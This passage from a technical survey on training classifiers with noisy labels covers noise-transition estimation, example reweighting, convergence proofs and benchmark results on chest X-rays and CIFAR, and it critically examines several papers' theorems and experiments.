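Zhu, Zhang and Ren developed a method for two-class problems in which the checked examples keep their noisy labels. Write η(x) for the clean probability of the positive class, η̃(x) for the probability of a positive noisy label, ρ₊ for the share of positive examples with a negative label, and ρ₋ for the share of negative examples with a positive label. The noise-matrix equation then becomes

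η̃(x) = (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) η(x) + ρ₋

If ρ₊ + ρ₋ is below 1, η(x) exceeds 1/2 exactly when η̃(x) exceeds

1/2 − (ρ₊ − ρ₋)/2

For the X-rays this threshold is 0.36. The image from the first section, whose noisy probability is 0.42, is above it.

The method has four steps:

1. Count the two flip rates on the clean set, and train a network on the noisy set to estimate η̃.
2. Give an example a positive label if its estimated η̃ is above the threshold by more than a safety margin τ, and a negative label if it is below by more than τ.
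3. Treat the remaining examples as ambiguous. Either ask experts to label them, or draw a random label for each one.
4. Train the final classifier on the new labels.

With τ = 0.05, the X-rays with η̃ between 0.31 and 0.41 would be ambiguous. These have a 42% to 58% true probability of an opacity. This range of true probabilities widens as the noise grows, because the true probability has to change more to move η̃ by the same amount.

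To protect against errors in the estimates, the margin has to exceed half the sum of the errors in the two flip rates plus the largest error in η̃ for any image. These errors are unknown in practice, so Zhu, Zhang and Ren choose τ by five-fold cross-validation on the clean set.

If no expert is available, the method inverts the equation above to estimate the clean probability of each ambiguous example. An X-ray with η̃ = 0.40 has an estimated 57% chance of an opacity. At the start of each pass through the data, the method labels it "opacity" with probability 0.57 and "no opacity" otherwise. With a fixed label, the network would be trained as if the 57% guess were certain, and it could memorise that label.

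Outside the ambiguous band, each example gets the label of its more likely class, which may not be its true class. An X-ray with a 60% chance of an opacity always gets the label "opacity". The ideal decisions stay the same, but the final classifier's output is no longer a good estimate of the probability of an opacity.

### How fast the errors shrink

Under class-dependent noise, Zhu, Zhang and Ren prove that the expected squared error of the combined estimate is at most of order

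1/n₀ + (a term for estimating η̃ from n noisy examples)

where n₀ is the number of clean examples. The clean set has to supply only two numbers, so doubling it halves its part of the bound.

Instance-dependent noise turns each flip rate into a function of the image, which a second network must learn from the clean set alone. The first term then becomes, up to logarithmic factors,

n₀^(−2p / ((2p + k)(d + 1)))

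where d is the number of input features, p measures how smooth the functions are, and k is the number of features on which they effectively depend. With d = 10, p = 2 and k = 2, the exponent is −0.06. Halving the bound would take about 90,000 times as many clean examples. This is an upper bound, so actual estimates may improve faster.

The effect of these errors on the final classifier depends on how the ambiguous examples are labeled. If experts label them, the bound on the excess error (the error rate above that of the best possible classifier) has the same order as for training on n clean labels. With random labels, the bound has an extra term. This term is of the same order as the squared error above if the share of examples near the 50% line shrinks in proportion to the width of the band. The theorems for neural networks cover a version that estimates the noise on one part of the noisy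 set and builds the new labels on another, whereas the algorithm uses the whole set for both.

The simulations are consistent with this. With 500 clean and 5,000 noisy examples, ten features, and flip rates of 0.3 and 0.1, training on the clean examples alone gave an excess error of 13.8 percentage points, and ignoring the noise gave 7.5. The random-label version gave 4.3, close to the 3.9 from training on true labels for all examples. Under instance-dependent noise with the same ten features and 1,000 clean examples, the random-label version did slightly worse than ignoring the noise (6.0 against 5.7 points). With 2,000 clean examples, it did better (5.0).

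Depending on the learner, the method can do worse than discarding the noisy data. When random forests replaced the neural networks in a problem with 100 features, the random-label version had an excess error of 8.1 points, compared with 5.1 for training on the 500 clean examples alone. A likely reason is that the forests estimated η̃ poorly.

### The pneumonia experiment

Zhu, Zhang and Ren also tested the method on the X-ray benchmark. A pretrained network converted each image into a list of features, and a small network learned to classify the features. Each trial randomly split the 26,684 images into 70% with noisy labels, 10% with clean labels, and 20% for testing. The table gives averages for the versions that assume class-dependent noise. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of opacities that the classifier finds and the share of its alarms that are correct. AUC is the probability that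 the classifier gives a random image with an opacity a higher score than a random image without one.

| Training labels | Accuracy | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean 10% only | 82.5% | 0.504 | 0.815 |
| Noisy 70%, noise ignored | 81.5% | 0.373 | 0.863 |
| New method, random labels for ambiguous images | 82.9% | 0.565 | 0.860 |
| New method, experts label a tenth of the noisy set | 83.1% | 0.568 | 0.862 |
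| New method, experts label all ambiguous images | 83.4% | 0.572 | 0.867 |
| True labels for the noisy 70% | 83.5% | 0.574 | 0.870 |

The gain in F1 is large, and the version without extra expert labels achieves most of it. The differences in accuracy are small, partly because a classifier that labels every image healthy would score 77.5%.

AUC hardly changes, and for the random-label version it is slightly lower than when the noise is ignored. This is because η̃ increases linearly with η under class-dependent noise, so both rank the images in the same order. A network that learns the noisy labels already ranks the X-rays well and mainly has the wrong threshold. Training on the noisy labels as they are and moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.36 could probably achieve most of the gain in F1. None of the compared methods does this, so the experiment does not show how much the relabelling adds.

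Estimating a separate flip rate for each image did not help. F1 was 0.548 with random labels and 0.569 with expert labels, slightly below the class-dependent versions. The clean set had only about 600 opacities for learning which ones the noisy labels tend to miss.

### What noisy labels alone can achieve

Without clean labels, the flip rates must be estimated from the extremes of η̃, which are 1 − ρ₊ and ρ₋ if both classes have anchor points. Reeve and Kabán (2019), in *Classification with unknown class-conditional label noise on non-compact feature spaces*, studied cases where η only approaches 0 and 1 among very rare examples. Their algorithm estimates η̃ by averaging the labels of neighbouring examples. It subtracts a margin of error before taking the maximum, since a chance run of identical labels in a sparse region would otherwise inflate the result.

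They derived the minimax rate, which is the fastest rate that any method can guarantee for the worst distribution of a given type. Up to logarithmic factors, the excess error falls as n^(−r), with

r = min{ gb(a + 1) / (g(2b + d) + ab), tb(a + 1) / (t(2b + d) + b) }

Here d is the dimension and b is the smoothness of η. The exponent a is how fast examples thin out near the 50% line, g is how fast the tails of the distribution thin out, and t is how fast η approaches 0 and 1 in those tails. The first term is the rate for clean labels. The second comes from having to estimate the flip rates, and it is smaller than the first when ta < g.

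For example, if a single feature has density ½exp(−|x|) and η(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−tx)), then a, b, g and d are all 1. At t = 1 both terms are 1/2, so not knowing the flip rates does not slow the rate. At t = 1/4 the second term is 2/7, so cutting the excess error tenfold takes about 3,200 times as much data, instead of 100 times.

The proof of the slower rate uses two distributions whose noisy labels look almost the same, but whose true probabilities lie on opposite sides of 50% for a large share of the examples. A learner that cannot tell the two apart must do badly on one of them.

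In such cases, a small number of clean pairs can replace a very large amount of noisy data. At t = 1/4, the error of Reeve and Kabán's flip-rate estimates shrinks as n^(−1/7) with n noisy examples, while the error from counting flips in n₀ clean pairs shrinks as n₀^(−1/2). Ignoring constants and logarithms, 1,000 clean pairs give the same error as about 30 billion noisy examples. Anchor-point estimates can also converge slowly when the data are high-dimensional. De Juan and colleagues show that with ten features and a smoothness of 1, the error can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/12), so halving it takes about 4,000 times as much data.

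Instance-dependent noise is even harder to handle. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, prove that no method trained on noisy labels alone can guarantee an excess error below a constant proportional to the average noise rate. This holds for any amount of noisy data, even if anchor points exist and few examples have class probabilities near 50%. If the flip rates can differ for every image, the labels of other images do not help decide between the two explanations of the X-ray in the first section. Im and Grigas conclude that learning needs either clean samples or strong assumptions. They also show that ordinary training that ignores the noise already matches this limit up to a constant factor.

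### When ignoring the noise is nearly optimal

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, take that last result further and argue that ignoring the noise is often the best policy. They measure how well the noisy labels point to the right class with a quantity called relative signal strength. For two classes it is

(η̃(x) − 1/2) / (η(x) − 1/2)

or zero if the two probabilities lie on opposite sides of 1/2. An X-ray with a 90% chance of an opacity has η̃ = 0.60 and a signal strength of 0.25. Every X-ray with a chance between 50% and 73% has a signal strength of zero, because its most likely noisy label is "no opacity".

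Let ε be the share of examples whose signal strength is at most κ, and let K be the number of classes. For the worst problem of this type, any method that sees only noisy labels has an excess error of at least

(1 − 1/K) ε + a term of order 1/(κ√n)

Training that ignores the noise has an excess error of at most ε plus a term that shrinks at the same rate as the one in the lower bound, up to logarithms and the complexity of the classifier. With ten classes, the part that never shrinks is ε in this upper bound and 0.9ε in the lower bound, so a more elaborate method can improve very little on ignoring the noise in the worst case.

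The worst case covers every pattern of noise, including patterns in which the labels are misleading and nothing in the data reveals it. A learner that has a clean set, or knows that the noise is class-dependent, has information that the theorem excludes. The X-ray results are consistent with this. Ignoring the noise gave an F1 of 0.373, and using two flip rates from a clean set helped raise it to 0.565.

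Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues also work out when ε can be zero, meaning that ordinary training on noisy labels converges to the best classifier. If every image belongs to one class with certainty, the only requirement is that the correct label remains the most common one for each image. The error rate can then vary from image to image and reach almost 90% with ten classes. For ε to be zero whatever the clean posteriors are, the noise must be symmetric at each image, though its rate can vary between images.

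The symmetric two-class case shows why this works. If a classifier is wrong with probability R and each label flips with probability e, the classifier disagrees with the noisy label with probability

e + (1 − 2e)R

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains that a noise rate below 1/2 preserves the order of classifiers by error rate, so the one that disagrees with the fewest noisy labels is still the best. But noise shrinks the differences between classifiers. With 40% noise, classifiers with error rates of 10% and 20% disagree with 42% and 44% of the labels, and distinguishing them takes roughly 25 times as many examples as with clean labels.

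These results concern the best classifier for the noisy labels, and a large network that memorises individual labels does not find it. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues therefore extract features with a network whose training used none of the noisy labels, then fit a linear classifier to those features. They used DINOv2, a large image model that learned from unlabelled images, and tested the approach on CIFAR-N, a version of the CIFAR images with labels from human annotators:

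| Labels | Linear classifier, noise ignored | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, aggregated from several annotators | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst labels (40% wrong) | 95.7% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-100N | 83.2% | 73.8% |

The comparison mostly measures the features, because the earlier methods largely had to learn theirs from the CIFAR images. But it also shows that a simple classifier on good features tolerates many human labeling errors. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues use linear classifiers trained on clean and noisy labels to estimate that the best decisions under the two kinds of labels differ on at most 4% of the images, even for the label set in which 40% of the labels are wrong.

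A noise model is therefore most useful when the errors are lopsided and many examples are ambiguous, as with the X-rays, or when most labels of some class are wrong. It also matters when people need accurate probabilities, because even symmetric noise distorts these. In all these cases, a few rates for whole classes are much easier to learn than a rate for each example. The difficulty of learning a rate for each example also affects methods that estimate noise this way for reward models, which score the answers of language models.

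A small clean set can also show whether ignoring the noise is safe. If 20% of a class is mislabeled, the estimate from ten checked images will average 20%, which is more than two standard errors below 50%. At 50% noise, the correct label might no longer be the most common one.

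## Proofs about what training converges to

The results so far concern the best matrix or classifier that the data could identify. Training may not reach it, and the first convergence proofs for learned example weights do little to rule this out.

### Stationary points of the clean loss

In Learning to Reweight, each update follows only the noisy examples whose gradients have a positive inner product with the clean gradient. To first order, every example that takes part lowers the clean loss. Write g_clean for the clean gradient, g_i for the gradient of noisy example i and n for the batch size. An update with step size α then lowers the clean loss by about

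(α/n) Σ_i max(g_clean · g_i, 0)²

Ren and colleagues assume that the clean loss has bounded curvature and the training gradients have bounded length. If the learning rate α is small enough, the clean loss never rises. After t updates, the smallest expected value so far of ‖g_clean‖², the squared length of the clean-loss gradient, is at most C/√t for some constant C, so halving this bound takes four times as many updates.

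The paper's limit on α is too high. The proof bounds the squared length of a sum of n vectors by the sum of their squared lengths, but this bound fails even for two identical vectors. The correct inequality has an extra factor of n, so with batches of 100 the largest safe α is 100 times smaller. The rest of the proof still works.

The proof also includes the clean images in the noisy set. Their gradients average to the clean gradient, so at least one of them always has a positive inner product with it. The constant C depends on how often a batch contains a given clean image, which is once in 500 batches if each batch takes 100 of 50,000 images. The bound uses only the progress from the clean images, so it would hold even if every other label were random. It therefore does not show that the other images help.

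Finally, the proof leaves out the step that rescales the weights to add up to 1. Without rescaling, the weights shrink along with the clean gradient, and training stops when the clean loss is flat. With rescaling, the three noisy examples from the earlier table keep their weights of 0.8, 0 and 0.2 even if the clean gradient becomes a thousand times smaller, so the network continues to train at full speed on examples chosen from a tiny, possibly meaningless signal.

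Shu and colleagues prove two theorems about Meta-Weight-Net. The first bounds the squared hypergradient for the weighting network's parameters by a constant divided by √S after S updates. The second shows that the gradient of the weighted training loss tends to zero. Both assume smooth losses, bounded gradients and a classifier step size of α = k/S, where k is a constant.

That step size makes the first theorem almost trivial. The hypergradient contains α as a factor, so its length is at most α times a constant. With α = k/S, its squared length is at most a constant divided by S², which is far below the theorem's bound. The bound therefore holds from the first update, before the weighting network has learned anything. The proof of the second theorem needs step sizes that add up to infinity, but S steps of size k/S add up to k. A step size of k/t at update t would meet the condition. In their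 class-imbalance experiments, Shu and colleagues kept the step size at 0.1 for the first 80 of 100 passes through the data.

Even with these repairs, the theorems would not rule out memorisation. Suppose a large network has fitted every wrong label in the noisy set and all 1,000 clean images. The loss gradient on every example is then close to zero, so the clean loss and the weighted training loss are both near a stationary point, whatever the weights are.

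### Why reweighting can end where ordinary training ends

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove a more discouraging result in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training. They consider any method that minimises a weighted loss, where each training example has a weight that may change at every update. They prove that if the model has more parameters than there are examples, such methods often end at the same model as ERM.

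A linear model with three parameters shows why. It predicts w · x, starts at w = 0 and trains with squared loss on two examples:

- x₁ = (1, 0, 1), with the correct label 1
- x₂ = (0, 1, 1), with the label −1, although its true label is 1

The gradient for each example is a multiple of its x, so w always has the form a·x₁ + b·x₂. Only a = 1 and b = −1 fit both labels, which gives w = (1, −1, 0). The example weights affect how fast training approaches this solution but not the solution itself. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01 and a step size of 0.1, the model's prediction for x₂ has the correct sign for about 270 updates, then turns negative and approaches the wrong label.

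Zhai and colleagues prove that weighted and unweighted training converge to the same linear model when the inputs are linearly independent and the training loss reaches zero. They extend the result to very wide, fully connected networks trained with squared loss, where the gap between the weighted and unweighted predictions shrinks to zero as the width grows. For classification with the logistic loss, linear models converge to the same maximum-margin classifier with or without weights. In a small test on six MNIST images, unweighted training (ERM) and two reweighting methods ended at the same linear model.

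This work mainly concerned groups that are rare in the training data. The consequence is worse when labels are wrong, because a network trained to zero loss without weighting has memorised all the wrong labels. A penalty on large parameter changes helps only if it is strong enough to lower training accuracy noticeably. That drop matters less when labels are noisy, since perfect training accuracy is a sign of memorisation.

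The theorem for wide networks assumes that every weight converges to a positive value. In the example, giving x₂ a weight of exactly zero from the start would lead to w = (0.5, 0, 0.5), which predicts 0.5 for x₂, the right sign. Meta-Weight-Net computes its weights with a function whose output is always positive, so it may well satisfy the assumption. But Learning to Reweight sets many weights to exactly zero. When Ren and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels to one class, ordinary training lost accuracy soon after the first cut in the learning rate, while Learning to Reweight kept its accuracy until the end.

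The theorem also assumes that training continues indefinitely. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping can help on some easy tasks, but they cite large benchmarks where reweighting did not improve much over ERM even with early stopping.

### When wrong examples reach a weight of zero

Zhang and colleagues object that this analysis leaves out the clean set and rules out weights of zero. They study a method that gives each noisy example a weight v_i between 0 and 1, starts it at 1/2, and updates it with the usual look-ahead step.

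They use two classes, with labels +1 and −1, and the squared loss ½(f(x) − y)². The gradient of this loss is the residual u = f(x) − y multiplied by ∇f(x), the gradient of the network's output. The inner product of the gradients of a noisy example i and a clean example j is therefore

g_i · g_j = u_i u_j K(x_i, x_j), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

K is the neural tangent kernel. It measures how much a training step on one image changes the output for another. The hypergradient for v_i is −α times the sum of these inner products over the clean set, so an outer step of size β changes the weight by approximately

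αβ · u_i · Σ_j K(x_i, x_j) u_j

The method then clips the weight to between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues make β inversely proportional to α, so αβ stays constant. This cancels the factor that makes the Meta-Weight-Net bound almost uninformative.

Suppose the clean set has one cat (+1) and one dog (−1), and K is 0.5 for two images of the same class and −0.5 for images of different classes. The network initially outputs zero for every image. The table gives the change in weight, divided by αβ, for two noisy images of cats, at the start of training and once the network's outputs are within 0.01 of the true labels.

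| Noisy example | Start of training | Clean residuals of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat labelled "cat" | +1 | +0.0001 |
| Cat labelled "dog" | −1 | −0.02 |

The theorem divides training into three phases:

1. **Early phase.** The residuals are still close to their starting values, so the weights of correctly labelled examples rise and those of wrongly labelled ones fall. With αβ = 0.1, the weights in the example reach 1 and 0 after five updates.
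2. **Filtering phase.** The wrong examples stay at zero and have no effect on the classifier. It trains on the correct ones, and its error on the clean set shrinks steadily.
3. **Post-filtering phase.** The clean residuals are now so small that approximation errors can outweigh the signal. The weights of wrong examples may become positive again.

The filtering phase lasts until the error on the clean set is of order α + d^(−1/4), where d is the width of the network. With 10,000 units per layer, the second term is 0.1, and reducing it to 0.01 would take 100 million units. The theorem doesn't establish whether the weights stay correct after that point. In a two-class MNIST experiment, the weights of mislabeled examples drifted slightly and slowly away from zero.

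This suggests stopping training when the clean loss levels off near zero. Freezing the example weights at that point should also work, because an example with a weight of exactly zero cannot affect the classifier. If training continues and the weights of mislabeled examples settle at positive values, the result of Zhai and colleagues applies again, and a wide enough network will eventually fit the wrong labels.

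The theorem assumes a very wide network, in which the kernel K hardly changes during training, and a kernel that separates the classes. For some γ > 0, K must be above γ for any two images of the same class and below −γ for any two images of different classes. This condition is strong, because one could then classify every image by the sign of its similarity to a single clean image, without any noisy labels. The theorem therefore explains how the clean set filters the noisy one only for data on which the noisy set is not needed. The same condition is why the theorem needs no limit on the number of wrong labels or on how they arise.

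Zhang and colleagues show that the condition can be weakened. If the clean residuals average close to zero, the kernel values may all be shifted by a constant. For the first update, the kernel only needs to separate the classes after the mean of the clean images' gradients is subtracted. The proof also needs the assumption, stated only in the appendix, that a clean image's residual does not change sign once it has become small. Without this assumption, the proof covers the filtering phase only until the network has nearly fitted the first clean image.

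### A cheaper rule based on features

The fading signal is a reason to remove the residuals from the weight update, as Zhang and colleagues do in their method based on last-layer features. For each noisy image, the method works as follows:

1. Subtract the average feature vector of the clean set from all features, and take the inner product of the noisy image's features with those of every clean image.
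2. Average these similarities for each class, and subtract the second-highest class average from all of them. Only the closest class then has a positive average.
3. Add up the similarities, counting those to clean images with the same label as positive and the rest as negative, with a smaller multiplier.
4. Move the weight in proportion to this score, and clip it to between 0 and 1.

The published formula subtracts the score in the last step, but the theory requires adding it, since correctly labelled images have high scores.

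Suppose a photograph of a cat has average similarities of 0.5 to cats, 0.1 to dogs and −0.6 to horses. After step 2 these become 0.4, 0 and −0.7. With one clean image per class and a multiplier of 1/2 for the other classes, the score is 0.75 if the noisy label is "cat", −0.9 if it is "horse" and 0.15 if it is "dog". The image therefore gains weight even if it is wrongly labelled "dog". In general, with a balanced clean set, an image labelled as its second-closest class gains weight whenever its similarity to that class is above zero. Training tends to pull the classes apart, which should make this rarer, but errors between similar classes are common in real labelling.

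The table compares test accuracies (%) with a clean set of 2,000 images. FINE filters the noisy set without clean labels. For Meta-Weight-Net, the table gives accuracy after both the last pass through the data and the best one.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric | CIFAR-10, 40% class-dependent | CIFAR-100, 20% symmetric | CIFAR-100, 50% symmetric | CIFAR-100, 40% class-dependent |
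|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.0 | 78.2 | 85.0 | 58.7 | 42.5 | 42.7 |
| FINE | 91.0 | 87.3 | 89.5 | 70.3 | 64.2 | 61.7 |
| Meta-Weight-Net, last | 85.8 | 74.5 | 77.8 | 63.0 | 46.5 | 45.3 |
| Meta-Weight-Net, best | 91.2 | 85.6 | 88.6 | 67.5 | 58.2 | 53.4 |
| Feature-based rule | 92.3 | 87.0 | 90.6 | 73.4 | 65.4 | 73.2 |

Meta-Weight-Net lost between 4.5 and 11.7 points from its best pass to its last, and on CIFAR-10 it ended below ordinary training. This fits both theorems, although the experiments used several classes and networks of finite width.

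The feature-based rule also did best on Clothing1M, the set of web photographs of clothing, with 74.2% against 73.3% for the next method and 68.9% for ordinary training. But nearly all the methods that Zhang and colleagues compared it with, on CIFAR and Clothing1M, use no clean set, so some of the gain must come from the 2,000 checked labels. Meta-Weight-Net is a fairer comparison because it does use a clean set, and the gain over its best pass is 1 to 2 points on CIFAR-10 and 6 to 20 points on CIFAR-100. The comparison leaves out Gold Loss Correction and Meta Label Correction, which also use clean labels.

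### The short horizon of one look-ahead step

The three-phase theorem concerns a case in which looking one step ahead is enough, but in general such a short horizon can mislead. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) found that methods that tune the learning rate by looking a few steps ahead choose rates that are much too small.

The cause is a conflict between directions in which the loss is steep and directions in which it is nearly flat. Suppose the curvature is 1 in a steep direction and 0.01 in a flat one, and the random choice of batches adds noise in the steep direction. Most of the remaining loss is in the flat direction. Each update removes 1% of the error there at a learning rate of 1, but only 0.1% at a rate of 0.1. After 500 updates, 0.7% of the original error remains at the higher rate and 61% at the lower one. But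 the higher rate also amplifies the noise in the steep direction, so the loss after the next update is higher than at the lower rate. A one-step look-ahead therefore selects the lower rate every time, even though training at the high rate and reducing it at the end would have given a much lower loss.

Wu and colleagues prove that the one-step choice of learning rate is optimal if the gradients have no noise or if the curvature and the noise are the same in all directions. Neither condition holds for most neural networks. In their experiments, the chosen learning rates were too small by several orders of magnitude even with a horizon of 100 steps. *Online Hyperparameter Meta-Learning with Hypergradient Distillation* (2021) reports the same problem with one-step hypergradients, and finds that convergence generally improved as the method gave more weight to earlier steps.

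For noisy labels, the bias matters whenever the outer choice can change the size of an update. Learning to Reweight limits this by making the weights in each batch add up to 1. The published code for Meta-Weight-Net does the same, although the equations in the paper do not. Nothing similar limits the update size when the outer choice is a noise matrix. In the one-weight example, which had no batch noise, the look-ahead step lowered the estimated flip rate because that sped up learning. With noisy batches, the bias that Wu and colleagues describe could raise the estimate, because a higher flip rate makes the updates smaller.

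### Many classifiers fit the same labels

The two-level problem assumes that each outer choice φ leads to one trained classifier, ŵ(φ). But a network with more parameters than examples usually has infinitely many solutions with the same training loss, so ŵ(φ) is undefined unless we specify how training starts and proceeds.

In the linear example, the result depends on where training starts. If x₂ has a weight of zero, every w that predicts 1 for x₁ solves the inner problem. Training from w = 0 ends at (0.5, 0, 0.5), which gets the sign of x₂ right. But if the weight of x₂ drops to zero only after the model has fitted both labels, training starts from w = (1, −1, 0). This w already predicts 1 for x₁, so the gradient is zero and w does not change. Removing a mislabelled example from training therefore does not undo its memorisation, at least without something else such as a penalty on large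 parameters.

*On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues, 2022) calls these two procedures cold-start and warm-start. A cold start trains the classifier from scratch after each outer update, which usually takes too much computation. A warm start continues from the current classifier, as all the methods with a look-ahead step do. The paper lists example reweighting as a problem with too many parameters at both levels, so different weights can also lead to the same classifier.

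They found that a warm-started classifier can absorb a surprising amount of information about the outer objective, even when the outer level chooses only a few numbers. In one illustration, the outer level learned two artificial training points, one per class. These points moved during training, and the warm-started classifier learned a wavy boundary between the classes that it could not have learned from two fixed points. This weakens the earlier argument that a noise matrix has too few entries for the classifier to overfit the clean labels. The matrix changes at every update, and thousands of successive matrices can carry much more information about those labels than the final one does. For the same reason, retraining from scratch with the final matrix or weights may give a different classifier.

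The exact hypergradient has a related problem. Its formula contains H⁻¹, the inverse of the inner loss's matrix of second derivatives, and H has no inverse if the inner problem's solutions form a continuous set. In *Select-then-differentiate*, Masiha, Shen and colleagues (2026) choose the inner solution with the lowest outer loss. They assume that the solutions form a single connected, smooth surface and that the inner loss rises at least quadratically away from it. If the best solution is unique, the outer objective is differentiable, and its gradient has the usual form with a pseudoinverse in place of H⁻¹. If two solutions tie, a small change in the outer variables can switch the selection from one to the other, which can create a kink in the outer objective. They construct an example with infinitely many such kinks in an arbitrarily small interval.

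Their method draws N approximate solutions at random, keeps the one with the lowest outer loss and computes the hypergradient there. The selection error shrinks as N^(−1/k), where k is the dimension of the solution surface. Halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many samples if k is 10, and k may be in the millions for a large network. In practice they use a variant that needs less computation. It improved test performance in an experiment on MNIST images with corrupted labels.

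If a network is large enough to memorise all the data, some classifier fits every noisy label and every clean one whatever weights the outer level chooses, provided that no image appears in both sets with different labels. Choosing the solution with the lowest clean loss therefore makes that loss zero for all weights, which gives no basis for preferring some weights to others. The approach makes sense for noisy labels only if something else, such as a limit on training time, stops the network from fitting every label.

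Many convergence proofs for two-level methods require a strongly convex inner loss, which has a single solution. *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (Qiu, Khanduri and Liu, 2026) proves convergence to a stationary point under a weaker error-bound condition. Its algorithm treats inner training as a black box that returns a classifier for each setting of the outer variables, and it changes those variables one at a time to measure how the classifier changes. Each outer update therefore needs a separate inner solution for every outer variable, which means 90 solutions for a ten-class noise matrix but 49,000 when every noisy example has its own weight.

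## Experiments on image classifiers

Most experiments start from a benchmark with reliable labels and damage the labels on purpose. To test Meta Transition Adaptation, Shu and colleagues worked in four steps:

1. Take the training images of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and keep the correct labels of 1,000 random images as the clean set.
2. Change the labels of the other images at random, according to a known noise matrix.
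3. Train a classifier on the noisy set, with the clean set as a guide.
4. Measure its accuracy on 10,000 test images with correct labels.

Because the experimenters choose the matrix, they can also measure how close the learned matrix comes to it. Natural errors rarely allow this.

### What the noise rates mean

The same noise rate can describe very different problems. Papers usually call class-dependent noise "asymmetric" when it favours particular wrong classes. On CIFAR-10, Shu and colleagues relabelled some trucks as automobiles, birds as airplanes, deer as horses and cats as dogs, and left the other six classes unchanged. An asymmetric rate of 80% therefore makes only 32% of all labels wrong. A classifier that learns these noisy labels perfectly misclassifies every truck, bird, deer and cat, so its accuracy cannot exceed 60%.

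Papers also define symmetric noise rates differently. At a rate of 80%, Shu and colleagues drew the new labels only from the nine wrong classes, so 20% of the labels stayed correct and each wrong class received about 9%. Kye and colleagues note that a network reproducing all their noisy labels would be right on 28% of the images, so they must have drawn from all ten classes. Their 80% noise is easier, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

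### Meta Transition Adaptation in 2020

The table gives test accuracies (%) at the highest noise rates that Shu and colleagues tried. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes and 100,000 training images, and its clean set has ten images per class. Fine-tuning means ordinary training on the noisy set, then on the clean set. The anchor-point method is the one by Patrini and colleagues that needs no clean labels.

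| Method | CIFAR-10, 80% symmetric | CIFAR-10, 80% asymmetric | CIFAR-100, 80% symmetric | CIFAR-100, 80% asymmetric | Tiny-ImageNet, 60% symmetric | Tiny-ImageNet, 60% asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 50.3 | 55.2 | 8.3 | 12.5 | 16.5 | 16.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 51.4 | 60.3 | 19.0 | 19.6 | 16.6 | 18.8 |
| Anchor-point method | 61.7 | 81.1 | 9.6 | 15.8 | 25.0 | 19.9 |
| Gold Loss Correction | 62.4 | 90.0 | 15.1 | 28.2 | 25.5 | 31.2 |
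| Meta-Weight-Net | 65.4 | 58.3 | 21.4 | 17.4 | 32.2 | 19.0 |
| Meta Transition Adaptation | 72.4 | 91.6 | 21.8 | 33.3 | 29.2 | 36.3 |

In the asymmetric CIFAR-10 column, ordinary training, fine-tuning and Meta-Weight-Net all score close to 60%, as they would if they had learned the wrong class for trucks, birds, deer and cats. The methods that use a noise matrix do far better, and even the anchor-point method reaches 81.1%, because the flips go only one way. Only real trucks carry the label "truck", so the image with the highest predicted probability of "truck" is very likely a truck and gives roughly the right row of the matrix. The anchor-point method fails on CIFAR-100, where each class has only 500 images.

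Meta-Weight-Net performs best on Tiny-ImageNet with symmetric noise. A noise matrix for 200 classes has 39,800 free entries to estimate, and the clean set has only 2,000 images. Meta-Weight-Net instead learns one curve with about 300 parameters, which is enough when every class has the same kind of errors. With asymmetric noise on the same images, its score is barely half that of Meta Transition Adaptation.

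Shu and colleagues also measured the error of the learned matrices under asymmetric noise. They divided the sum of the absolute differences between true and estimated entries by the sum of the true entries. An error of 0.323 means that an average row has about 16% of its probability in the wrong columns. S-Model trains the matrix as an extra network layer on the noisy labels alone.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 20% | CIFAR-10, 80% | CIFAR-100, 20% | CIFAR-100, 80% |
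|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor-point method | 0.163 | 0.342 | 0.446 | 1.691 |
| Gold Loss Correction | 0.051 | 0.206 | 0.251 | 0.676 |
| S-Model | 0.233 | 0.363 | 1.071 | 1.806 |
| T-Revision | 0.081 | 0.265 | 0.346 | 1.699 |
| Meta Transition Adaptation | 0.046 | 0.097 | 0.188 | 0.323 |

S-Model, T-Revision and Meta Transition Adaptation all started from the Gold Loss Correction estimate of the matrix. The estimates from S-Model and T-Revision, which learned from noisy labels alone, moved away from the true matrix, while the estimate from Meta Transition Adaptation, which followed the clean loss, moved towards it. Because all three had the same starting point, this is the best evidence in the paper that the clean loss improves the matrix.

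Reducing the error in the estimated transition matrix may improve the classifier only slightly. On CIFAR-10 with 80% asymmetric noise, Meta Transition Adaptation had half the matrix error of Gold Loss Correction but was only 1.6 points more accurate. Its largest accuracy gain on CIFAR-10 was ten points, at 80% symmetric noise, but Shu and colleagues report no matrix errors for that setting. When Kye and colleagues supplied the true matrix in six CIFAR-10 settings, accuracy changed by at most 1.2 points for Gold Loss Correction and at most 0.7 points for FasTEN without label correction.

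Meta Transition Adaptation also beat ordinary training when the labels had no noise, by 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 on CIFAR-100. The true transition matrix is then the identity, so the gain cannot come from modelling label errors. Shu and colleagues suggest that the learned matrix lets the classifier keep some probability on similar classes, as it would if it were trained on labels from several people who sometimes disagreed. In a small test on CIFAR-10, their classifier generalised to new image collections about as well as one trained on such human label distributions.

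### How fair the comparisons are

All the methods in the first table had the same clean images but used them differently. Fine-tuning and Meta-Weight-Net used them in training. Shu and colleagues write that the other baselines used them as a validation set to choose between trained models. Gold Loss Correction must also have used them to estimate its matrix. The original version of that method also trains the final classifier on them, but Shu and colleagues don't say whether theirs did.

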